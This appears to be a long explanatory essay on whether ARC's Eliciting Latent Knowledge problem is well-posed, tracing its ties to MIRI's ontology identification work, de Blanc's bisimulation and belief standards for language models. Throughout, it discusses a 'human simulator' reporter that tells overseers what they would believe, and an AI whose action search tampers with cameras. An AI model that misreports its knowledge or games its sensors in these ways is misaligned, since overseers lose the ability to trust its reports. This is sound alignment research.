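# Is Eliciting Latent Knowledge Well-Posed? Ontology Mismatch and the Ontology Identification Problem

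## Eliciting latent knowledge and MIRI's earlier ontology identification problem

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The problem is to train an AI to report what it knows about the world, including facts its overseers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC).

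An AI that predicts the world well must have some internal model of it. ARC hopes to train a component that translates this model into the one people use. Whether that goal is well-defined depends on how the two models relate. An agent's ontology is the set of variables and concepts in which it models the world. An ontology mismatch arises when the AI's model lacks the variables that human questions refer to, or gives them another meaning. It is then no longer obvious that there is one correct translation. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment group, had been working on a closely related problem since at least 2011, under the name of ontology identification.

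### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The actuators are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates them. Its core is a predictor, a trained model that forecasts what the camera will show next from the camera feed so far and a candidate sequence of actions. People judge forecast footage, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose forecast footage looks good.

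Footage of a diamond on its pedestal does not prove that the diamond is there. A thief may have left a fake or tampered with the camera. The AI's own search may also choose actions that interfere with the camera, since it selects only for good footage. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat every camera. They also think something has already gone wrong if people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault itself.

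Their alternative starts from the idea that the predictor must already represent the missing fact in some form. If it correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, something in its computation must reflect the doctoring. So they propose adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

To work out what a reporter might learn, ARC assumes a simple predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Each node has a probability distribution that depends on the values of the nodes pointing into it, and together these define a joint distribution over all the variables. The predictor observes some nodes, such as the earlier footage and the chosen actions. Others are latent variables, which it infers but never observes, such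 as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a particular wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the observed nodes at their known values, computes the distribution over the rest, and reads off the part about the later footage.

ARC does not believe that real neural networks are this simply structured. It argues that a predictor could still be a Bayes net and that nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to give false answers, so a training method that fails in this case is not good enough.

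The people in the story also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. Write *z* for the predictor's latent variables, *h* for the human ones, and *v* for the whole visible record (earlier footage, actions, later footage). ARC contrasts two reporters:

- The direct translator, which is the one ARC wants, takes the values the predictor has inferred for *z* and applies a function *f* to get the human variables: *h* = *f*(*z*).
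- The human simulator, which is the one ARC fears, uses the predictor only for the visible record. It then computes P(*h* | *v*) in the human net, which is what a person would conclude after seeing the same footage and actions.

In ARC's illustration of the direct translator, the human net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one node for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Here *f* is easy to write down, since it only has to search the points for the diamond and return the human description that covers its location.

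People can only label cases where they are confident of the answer, so ARC imagines training data from a vault run by a weak AI, where any attempts at tampering are obvious. In all these cases, what a person would conclude is true. The direct translator gives the correct label because it has the facts, and the human simulator gives it because it reproduces the process that generated the labels. Both get the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), so the data do not steer gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to lower the loss) towards one over the other. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the mistake. The two reporters disagree only later, when a stronger AI finds a plan whose tampering no reviewer can detect, and the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone while the human simulator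 answers that it is safe.

These terms are still in use; *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, uses both to introduce the problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest AI. However, they assume a shared list of named variables, so their result does not address ontology mismatch.

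### Three questions about the translation

Most work on ELK is about how to get the direct translator instead of the human simulator. This assumes that *f* is a definite thing that training might or might not find. In mathematics, a problem is well-posed when it has a solution, the solution is unique, and it varies continuously with the data. For ELK, continuity matters less than being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the three questions are whether a right answer exists, whether there is only one, and whether anyone could recognize it. Neither ARC nor MIRI divides the problem this way, but doing so helps separate some arguments that are otherwise easy to confuse.

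A correct translation clearly exists in the example with points in space. One might not exist if the predictor forecast the footage using variables that don't determine whether there is a diamond.

The function might not be unique, because several functions could agree on every case that people have ever considered and disagree on others, with nothing in the human concept that determines which is correct.

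Even if exactly one *f* is right, there might be no test that distinguishes it from a wrong one. The human simulator, for example, fits the training data as well as the right *f* does.

Translating a model's ontology into a human one can fail in three ways, with different consequences. There may be no translation, in which case better training methods cannot find one. There may be several, in which case somebody has to choose between them, and the choice may not be a factual one. Or there may be a right translation that we cannot recognise, in which case the goal is still well defined but we lack the evidence to tell whether we have reached it. MIRI's earlier work ran into versions of all three problems, mostly without separating them.

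### De Blanc's ontological crises

The first write-up of the problem that ARC knows of is Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), written when he was at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. De Blanc was concerned with goals, whereas ARC is concerned with questions. He considers an agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each state of the agent's model of the world. If the agent later replaces that model with a better one, the states it scored may not exist in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent schooled in classical physics whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear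 at all, the goal no longer determines which states are good.

Stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would avoid this problem, since those inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. Any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. The SmartVault example later raises a similar concern.

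De Blanc proposes to translate the goal instead. If there were a map φ from states of the new model, O₁, to states of the old model, O₀, the agent could score a new state *s* by translating it and then applying the old utility function *U*, which gives *U*(φ(*s*)). De Blanc lets φ be probabilistic, so a new state may correspond to a mixture of old ones. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. The mapping should be exact when the two models have identical structure, and nearly exact when their structures are nearly identical.

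To turn this into a calculation he borrows bisimulation from computer science, the idea that each of two systems can simulate the other. Start from a state in the new model. Translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the effect of some action, and translate the result back with a second map, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The outcome should match what the new model predicts directly. If the matrix T holds the probabilities of moving between states under action *x*, and A holds the probabilities of what the agent sees in each state, the requirements are

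φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀ φ ≈ A₁,

along with the same two conditions in the opposite direction. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of maps that makes the total smallest.

De Blanc tests his method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and has the goal of standing at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random guesses and got stuck in several different local optima, so he reports the best of ten runs. In that run, the two ends map to the two ends, the second square maps to the old second, and the fourth maps to the old third. The new middle square has no counterpart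 and splits almost evenly between the old second (0.503) and the old third (0.496). The translated goal gives the right end a score of 1 and every other square a score of 0, which is the intuitively correct result.

The example comes out well partly because the goal concerns an end of the corridor, and the agent can see the ends. If the goal had been to stand on the second of the four squares, the same map would award about half a point for standing in the middle of the five. That value follows from the structure of the two models, but it is hard to say what would make it correct, since the original goal did not cover a middle square. Translating the middle square into the old model and back also gives only a 28 per cent chance of returning to it, according to the published figures. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite list of states and fixed sensors, and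 the computation becomes intractable when the models are large.

### The diamond maximizer

MIRI's best-known version of the problem is a thought experiment in *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, an online reference work to which MIRI researchers contributed. The task is to write a program that has unlimited computing power and turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is the goal because the amount of it looks easy to define, as the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. If a programmer can't specify even that, they are unlikely to be able to specify anything people value more.

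The natural starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its sense data and rewards in response to its actions. It gives simpler programs more weight, drops those that predict wrongly, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. To make it pursue diamonds, one would need to inspect each surviving program and work out how much diamond is in the world it describes.

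There is no general way for a utility function to count diamonds by inspecting the programs AIXI uses to predict its webcam. The programmers know what a program's output means, because it is a forecast of the webcam's bits, but the program's internals can take any form. They may include an atom-by-atom model of the world, but nobody knows its format or where to look. Arbital gives an extreme case, in which the program simulates an entire universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and predicts the webcam. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to find that civilisation, decode its thinking and locate whatever concept it has that resembles diamond, and this would work only if the civilisation had already done the count. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds would not solve the problem, since it could put pictures in front of its own webcam.

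The next idea is to restrict what the agent can believe. Programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei could build an agent, AIXI-atomic, that only considers hypotheses describing a universe of classical atoms in one fixed format. The format represents each atom as a token with a type number, such as 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Counting diamond is then a trivial matter of finding every carbon atom whose list contains exactly four other carbon atoms. This should work in a universe that consisted of classical atoms.

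In our universe the agent eventually meets evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would keep counting those. This step, described in Arbital as utility rebinding, has no known candidate formula. AIXI-atomic cannot take the step because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. It has to explain the new data with classical atoms, and the simplest such explanation is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. "Carbon" still means a token of type 6, but the only such tokens are now in the imagined outer universe that contains the computer. The agent will act to increase the diamond there, and its goal no longer includes the diamonds in our world. It is unclear what the agent would do in practice.

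In ELK's terms, this agent could predict what the camera shows very well, and a question about carbon would have a definite answer in its model. But the answer would be about something else, because in this kind of mismatch a word stays in use after its meaning has changed.

Letting the agent believe in nuclei fixes that failure but exposes another. Ordinary carbon nuclei have six neutrons, while carbon-14 has eight and forms the same chemical bonds. The old definition doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because the people who wrote it had never heard of neutrons. "Six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" both fit everything they meant. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much we should care about it, once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Any rule for rebinding settles such cases,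 so choosing a rule involves a value judgement, whether or not anyone intended one. This is a failure of uniqueness, and a better view of the agent's internals would not fix it.

The ontology identification problem can arise without new physics. A realistic agent would keep several levels of description, thinking of an aeroplane's wings when it does aerodynamics and of atoms when it does chemistry. It would also change how it represents diamond just for efficiency, long before it overturned any theory. Letting the agent ask its programmers when it is unsure may only move the difficulty, because it would then have to identify the programmers in its new model.

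One remedy Arbital suggests is a more readable space of hypotheses, such as Bayes nets that unfold over time. An agent could then search its model for the cause of pictures of diamonds, which would make no sense in an arbitrary program. The entry acknowledges that the net might itself just be simulating some other program. ARC's test case starts from roughly this point, assuming that the predictor is a Bayes net but leaving open which nodes correspond to what.

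One commenter on the entry thought the difficulty came only from the choice of example. The commenter argued that nobody sensible would hard-code a definition of diamond. An agent would have to learn what words refer to, and whatever mechanism taught it the meaning of "programmer" under the old physics could teach it again under the new physics. I think most readers will find this fair as a criticism of AIXI-atomic.

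It has less force against ELK, because a reporter is such a learned link between words and the world, and the human simulator is one way the learning can go wrong without anyone noticing.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives the diamond example a more formal setting. He wants to score how well an agent achieves goals in the world, and he rules out scores that depend on what the agent observes. An agent rewarded for smiling faces in its video feed can hold a photograph of them up to the camera. The score has to depend on what actually happened, such as the number of suitably bonded carbon atoms added up over time. His framework represents what happened as a computer program plus a record of observations and actions, so someone has to find the atoms in that representation. Soares thinks it plausible that any detailed model of a world containing diamond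 has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. He expects the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases if the model is quantum-mechanical, and he calls de Blanc's treatment preliminary and the problem open.

In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) also ask which types of world model are amenable to ontology identification, which bears directly on the question of existence. The name may also cover more than one problem, as *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues. The thesis treats changes in how finely a model divides the world as one broad category among several. De Blanc's fifth square would belong in that category, while AIXI-atomic's imaginary computer seems to be a different kind of problem.

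### What ARC changed

When ARC announced its report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and called this closely related to ontology identification. In the report, ARC says that readers who find ELK important should give significant credit to the MIRI researchers who took an interest in the problem much earlier. ARC considered "narrow ontology identification" as a title. It chose a new name after talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, because the focus had shifted and it wanted a term that would mean more to people who work on machine learning.

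ARC's largest change to the problem is to restrict it to what it calls narrow elicitation, which requires good answers only in cases as clear-cut as sensor tampering. MIRI's discussions focus on edge cases and on translations robust enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. ARC's version covers whether somebody has put a screen in front of the camera, but not whether carbon-14 is really carbon. This restriction makes it much less important that there be only one correct translation, provided that the clear-cut cases stay clear-cut when the AI's ontology is strange.

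ARC also changed the setting. De Blanc and Arbital consider an agent that revises its own model and must carry its goal over to the new one, while ARC considers a model that gradient descent has already trained and a second component that must learn to interpret it. Christiano and colleagues regard this as mostly a difference of framing, but think it makes the discussion more concrete and may suggest new approaches.

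ARC's remaining difference from MIRI is more fundamental: it presumes less that the inside of the predictor would look like a world model at all. ARC keeps the term "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor does probabilistic inference in a model that corresponds somehow to the human one, and treats ELK as the wider problem. Even in that narrower case, ARC worries most about messy mismatches, where the AI's working parts are nothing that a person would recognise as concepts. It worries less about the textbook mismatch between everyday objects and atoms, or about an AI that forecasts society from alien principles that never mention individual people. Large language models already contain a good deal of computation that nobody can interpret, and ARC thought it possible that this would get worse as models improved. ARC could not say whether ontology identification accounted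 for 50 per cent of ELK's remaining difficulty or 5 per cent.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" raises a specific objection to de Blanc's bisimulation. Suppose the world is in state X, where a thief has rigged the sensors so that to a human everything looks like state Y, with the diamond safe. De Blanc's criterion favors a map under which the human model predicts the right observations and the right changes over time. If the rigging is good enough, every later frame will match what a person would expect of a safe diamond. The map that sends X to Y therefore scores best, ahead of the honest map that sends X to "a situation where the sensors look like Y".

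ARC's own attempts to favour the direct translator run into similar trouble. ARC considered penalising complicated reporters, hoping that translating between two models would be simpler than fully copying human reasoning. But the size of the human simulator depends only on the human's net, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor's net, so the penalty favours the simulator once the predictor is large enough. Bisimulation fails for a different reason, but it also leads to a map that reproduces what people would believe. In both cases a correct translation may well exist, but the criterion meant to select it favours something else.

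## Why ARC worked without a definition of knowledge or translation

If people can label only the cases they understand, one remedy is to help them understand more, so that their labels cover cases the human simulator gets wrong. In ARC's argument, ontology mismatch is the obstacle to this remedy. Christiano and colleagues try three increasingly ambitious versions of the remedy.

In the mildest version, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a colleague who is watching, and then labels the footage. The operator knows which trick they used, so a reporter that copied the onlooker would get some labels wrong. But a reporter that reasoned as well as possible within human concepts would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics no human knows. In the next version, AI assistants teach people new science. ARC worries that this would take too much computation, since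 gradient descent may acquire predictive knowledge with far less computation than anything resembling science.

The most ambitious version, imitative generalization, searches for the change to a person's Bayes net that would lead them to make the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. A learned function predicts what the person would forecast after adopting a given change. Someone who adopted the winning change could label footage using everything that gradient descent can discover.

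This works only if the search leaves the familiar nodes unchanged. ARC would like it to add, for example, a better account of transistors without changing "diamond" or "robber". In the worst case, the net that predicts best has no such nodes, and a person who adopts it can label only the observations. A net could also keep a node called "diamond" but change what it stands for, which ARC considers just as bad, or worse if nobody notices.

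People could still study the new net. ARC compares them to people who live in a simulation and get its source code from aliens. Working out the code from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching it to everyday life might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. ARC doesn't want to rely on this. It wants a description of how people would recognize the right match for any net, but it doesn't have one.

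### Which mismatches matter

ARC considers the standard example of ontology mismatch, between everyday objects and atoms, useful as an illustration but unlikely to occur and relatively benign. Scientists are good at tracking how a new theory implements an old one, so science might work better than gradient descent in this case, and the right translation should be fairly easy to identify.

Christiano and colleagues take it for granted that if an AI forecast society from principles that never mention individual people, one could still translate those principles into predictions about individuals. They offer no such assurance about messier mismatches, which worry them most. They only sketch examples of these, such as rules of thumb about how to think that are tangled up with beliefs about the world, or reasoning over a mass of correlations with no hierarchy of concepts. Such a predictor would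 capture regularities that are real but might have no short explanation in human terms. ARC also finds it plausible that AI cognition will be mostly familiar, but doesn't think anyone knows enough to be confident of that.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, have since made a broader case that the concepts differ. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they argue that people need new words for machine concepts, and they expect that even concepts humans and machines seem to share would differ on close inspection. Some of their evidence comes from games. The 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues write that the idea behind it is still not understood. In earlier work, Kim and other researchers extracted chess concepts that were new to humans from the program AlphaZero and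 taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that larger models will converge on human concepts. They argue that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap, since by definition they do things people don't know how to do.

But the difference in concepts is a premise of their argument, and the chess result shows that people can learn at least some alien concepts. The game examples concern ideas that machines have and people lack, and ARC allows a reporter to leave those out. The harder case for a reporter is a human concept with no counterpart in the machine. Chess is weak evidence for that case because AlphaZero plays on the same board with the same pieces as a grandmaster.

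### Translation as two maps

The direct translator is supposed to apply a function *f* that turns the predictor's variables into human ones. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do" and not even a reason to expect that such functions exist.

What they have is an intuition. Both the predictor and the human make good predictions, so each of their models must correspond to reality in some way that makes the predictions good. Call the map from the predictor's variables to reality α, and the map from reality to the human variables β. Direct translation applies one after the other:

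*h* = *f*(*z*) = β(α(*z*)).

ARC's example of a predictor with one node for each point in space shows what this would involve. Suppose the node for a spot inside the vault has the value "diamond". Under α, this means that there is a diamond at that spot in the real world. Under β, that fact becomes the human description "inside the SmartVault". If the predictor is unsure where the diamond is, the translator can add up probabilities. With a single diamond,

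P("inside the SmartVault") = the sum, over all positions *p* in the vault, of P(diamond at *p*).

The option "inside a robber's pack" is harder to check because a pack moves, so the translator has to find the pack among the occupied positions before it can check whether the diamond is inside. The method is still clear, because both models describe matter located in space and can be matched by location.

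The sociological predictor's variables are compatible with many different arrangements of individual people, so α does not pick out a single state of reality, and β may give different answers for different arrangements. Someone would have to assign weights to the arrangements. The two-map picture also leaves open what makes α the right map. ARC thinks a better philosophical account of this might be one route to solving ELK, but isn't sure that a solution needs one.

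ARC offers an example where the right translation is clear, rather than a general account of translation. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps according to fixed rules about how many of a cell's neighbours are alive. In ARC's version, the predictor models individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid. To explain the counts, people suppose that there are objects, including one of size 5 that moves diagonally. This object is a glider, a moving pattern of five live cells. When asked whether the object is at some place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities the predictor assigns to every history in which the glider pattern appears there. The human simulator works out the block counts and infers what a person would conclude from them.

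This is convincing for gliders but less so for "Active", the catch-all term ARC's imaginary observers use for things that grow and shrink at random, because it is hard to see which pattern of cells the term should refer to.

### Seven signs that a model knew better

ARC's success condition is that the model never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. ARC has no formal definition of "knows", but it lists seven features that together would strongly suggest that a model that answered A knew that A′ was better. In the table, Z is the thing in the world that the question is about.

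| Sign | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about Z, both in this case and in the relevant training cases | Clear meaning |
| A and A′ are very different, relative to any uncertainty or vagueness about Z | Size of the error |
| Z has observable effects that people roughly understand | Human causal knowledge |
| The model can predict how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly where people can judge Z, if that lowered its loss | Behaviour, actual and hypothetical |
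| Z matters to the loss: different outputs would have scored very differently if Z "had been different" | A counterfactual |
| Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation causes the lower loss | Correlation and causation |
| In this case, because of that same feature, the model's outputs score much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than in a counterfactual where A is better | A counterfactual |

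Correlation alone cannot distinguish a feature that tracks the diamond from one that tracks what people believe about it, because in the training data people's beliefs match whether the diamond is there. For the word "robustly" to exclude the second feature, we have to decide in which situations the correlation must hold.

The person applying the test must also choose the counterfactual, because ARC specifies only "some kind of counterfactual". Suppose a thief hangs a screen that shows a perfect picture of the diamond and then takes the real one, and the predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond. If the diamond had still been there, the camera would have shown the same picture with or without the screen. The forecast would have scored equally well, so the last sign in the table is missing even though the predictor seems to know about the theft. The test works better when the question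 is whether someone has tampered with the camera. If the theft had happened without the screen, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal and the forecast of a diamond would have scored badly.

Christiano and colleagues do not present their list of seven signs as a definition of knowledge. They say they can't test for the signs in an arbitrary case, and they accept that a model might show all seven and still, intuitively, not know. They leave the final decision to human judgement, and they do not expect a formal statement of the problem until somebody has solved it. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, later tried to supply the missing definitions.

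### Narrow elicitation and its borderline cases

The lack of a definition is less pressing because ARC restricts itself to narrow elicitation. It considers only questions that already mean something to the person asking, in cases where anyone who understood what was happening would find the answer unambiguous. The reporter does not have to explain new concepts, and it may attribute to chance whatever the human model treats as noise. ARC thinks this may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves, and if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong.

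The borderline cases show that ARC cares less about how to classify an object than about why it looks the way it does. One is a version of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after all its planks have been replaced. An AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. ARC wants the answer "yes", even though the AI may have no persistent object called a chair, because the human model uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair looks unchanged. If someone has secretly swapped in a lookalike, even one tiny piece at a time, the reporter must not say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. ARC doesn't need to decide whether a chair rebuilt in this way counts as the same one.

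In another case, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party. ARC would intuitively like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because the real cause of the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma is the best candidate for what the word refers to. If a poisoner had made the guests ill instead, the reporter should say that miasma was not the cause, since the pattern only happens to look the same.

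The last case is a strawberry that an AI has made from scratch. ARC does not require a correct answer to whether it is really a strawberry, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. But ARC wants clear answers about where it came from. A normal strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. A strawberry assembled by alien means has no such history, and the reporter should not invent one, though it could answer, "Something beyond your ken happened."

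These answers are sensible, but ARC would not accept a miasma case as a counterexample to a proposed method. ARC thinks the human idea of miasma is too vague to support unambiguous statements, so deciding what the reporter should do is a problem for philosophy, not machine learning. But the restriction to narrow questions then excludes the clearest example of the mismatch that makes translation doubtful, since miasma is a human variable plainly missing from the AI's model. MIRI's diamond maximizer had a similar problem when its programmers' idea of carbon had to be matched to nuclear physics.

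### Can the definition wait?

ARC defends working without definitions of knowledge or translation by arguing that every known method fails in cases where the failure is clear without them. Once a method is good enough for people to argue about whether the AI "really knew", researchers will have made a lot of progress.

The results of ARC's prize contest in early 2022 support the first half of this. *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals, most of which fall into a few families, and gives at least one counterexample for each family. One family penalized reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief raises a screen faster in each of a series of thefts, until it goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator then switches abruptly from "gone" to "safe", while the direct translator keeps answering "gone". But a predictor might store its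 picture of the world as sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the text and reverses the meaning. The penalty would then fall on the honest reporter. Another family trained a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, in the hope that an honest reporter would need only small updates. This fails if a predictor that models cells in the Game of Life begins to model gliders as well, because the translator then needs a new part, and a human simulator may be simpler to add.

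Readers can follow these arguments without a theory of knowledge. One clear failure is enough to reject a method meant to work in the worst case, and for that purpose ARC could reasonably start without defining knowledge or translation.

This reasoning is less reassuring when the mismatch is messy. ARC runs its research as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another describes a predictor that defeats it. The first player must then say what the desired reporter would do with that predictor. This is easy if the predictor is a Bayes net over positions in space, but perhaps nobody could do it for a tangle of correlations. ARC acknowledges this and plans to turn to such cases after solving the clear ones.

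A question about whether the diamond is there can have a clear answer even when the predictor's internal workings are messy. But it may be unclear whether the predictor knows that answer. Suppose it forecasts normal footage only because footage has usually looked normal after similar sequences of actions. If the diamond is gone, a reporter that says "safe" is wrong, but it may not be contradicting anything the predictor knows. ARC's condition forbids only answers that the model unambiguously knows to be worse, so the harder it is to say what a predictor knows, the easier the condition is to satisfy. A method could therefore pass without eliciting knowledge, because nothing in the predictor clearly counts as knowledge.

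### Standards for belief in language models

Two philosophers have proposed more explicit standards. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal representation in a large language model must be like before it is useful to call it a belief. They give four criteria, each a matter of degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
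- *Coherence*: it respects logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, when it decides what to output.

Experiments with probes, small separate models that read a network's internal state, show why a single criterion is not enough. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, and the probes scored well. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence alone is also not enough, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

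Like ARC, Herrmann and Levinstein restrict their tests to settled, unambiguous claims. They acknowledge that, on such claims, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A probe that had learned one of those properties would pass, much as the human simulator does in training. Researchers can also check whether the model uses the representation by altering it and seeing whether the model performs worse. But a liar benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, so a full test requires knowing what the model is trying to do with its beliefs.

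Uniformity is most relevant to messy mismatches. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements in a network's internal space can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity, and add that better tools might find uniformity where simple probes do not. They also accept that a language model may have no representation that meets their standards, in which case talking about its beliefs would not be very helpful. There would then be nothing to elicit, and ARC's problem statement has no separate category for this outcome.

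### Finding a glider by its effects

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later tried to locate things inside a model without first saying which variables they correspond to. *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes hypothetical scientists who do not know the rules of the game and see only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps. This actually happens on 0.01 per cent of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that an object travels from A to B and call it a glider, but they do not know what it looks like.

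The scientists train a model that reproduces the sensor readings, and suppose that it works by filling a grid at random and running the true rules. They then look for the reason the model produces the A-B pattern so often. An argument that treats all cells as independent cannot explain it. A better argument is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance and usually nothing gets in the way, so the glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps, passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. This gives a rate of about 0.004 per cent, which is crude but far closer to the actual rate. To decide whether a new A-B pattern is due to a glider, the scientists check whether the events in the argument took place. Ideally a program would do all of this, so that nobody would have to understand the model.

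Several causes can produce the same pattern, so the scientists require an explanation to cover most of the correlation in the training data, say 99.9 per cent. If some explanation meets that threshold but does not cover the new case, they flag the case as possibly not a glider.

The method is too strict. It would flag a glider gun, a pattern that emits a stream of gliders, as an anomaly, because the argument covers gliders that form by chance at the start. The scientists want to detect gliders however they form. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of both sensors firing, which should be the glider itself and not whatever made it. But it is unclear what it means for two events to be correlated in a single case, and ARC researchers say they are not sure the idea will work. The method might also flag everything. Any explanation can be split into the cases where some rare condition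 holds and the cases where it doesn't, and dropping the part that covers the new case still leaves an explanation of nearly all the training data.

The approach answers questions about strawberries that ARC had earlier left open. It treats a strawberry as whatever normally causes the shape, colour, seeds and flavour to occur together. A berry that a robot picks in a field should count, given the same repair. An atom-for-atom replica does not, because a copying machine rather than the usual ancestry explains why its properties go together. The post's author first thought this was a bug but came to think it exactly right, because an AI asked to move someone across a room should not kill them and build a copy on the other side.

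This proposal for what *f* should do doesn't require the AI to have a node for strawberries, but it does require the observations to have one dominant reason inside the model. It also leaves people to choose the observations and the threshold. ARC expects the same ideas to carry over to messier systems, but its worked example is a model that simulates every cell by the true rules, which is very far from a messy mismatch.

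## Abram Demski's attempts to say what translation means

ARC put off defining knowledge and translation because it could find clear failures without definitions. Abram Demski thought that a solution might need them. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski (2022) treats ELK as a problem of semantics, which concerns what gives a word, a belief or an internal state its meaning. If we could say what makes one of the predictor's states about the diamond, we could also say what a translator has to preserve.

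Demski thinks the familiar comparison of beliefs to a map leaves out the important part. A belief is supposed to be true if it corresponds to the territory, but the comparison doesn't explain what that correspondence consists of. The logician Alfred Tarski's formula, on which "the moon is made of blue cheese" is true exactly when the moon is made of blue cheese, names the correspondence but offers no guidance in unclear cases.

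### The radical interpreter and the third-person perspective

The predictor is trained only to predict its observations. The obvious notion of truth for such a system is whether its forecasts are correct, and by that standard there are no truths about a diamond that nobody can see. Demski calls this a first-person perspective. Each such agent develops a private language for describing what its own sensors will show, and different agents have different sensors, so it isn't clear what it would mean to translate beliefs from one language into another.

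Philosophers have studied a similar problem called radical interpretation, the problem of working out what a stranger believes and means from scratch. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to a 1973 article by Donald Davidson and a 1974 reply by David Lewis. Davidson's interpreter sees only behaviour. According to *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), this interpreter cannot ask for explanations, and so has to form hypotheses and test them against events in the outside world. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to derive his beliefs, desires and meanings from them.

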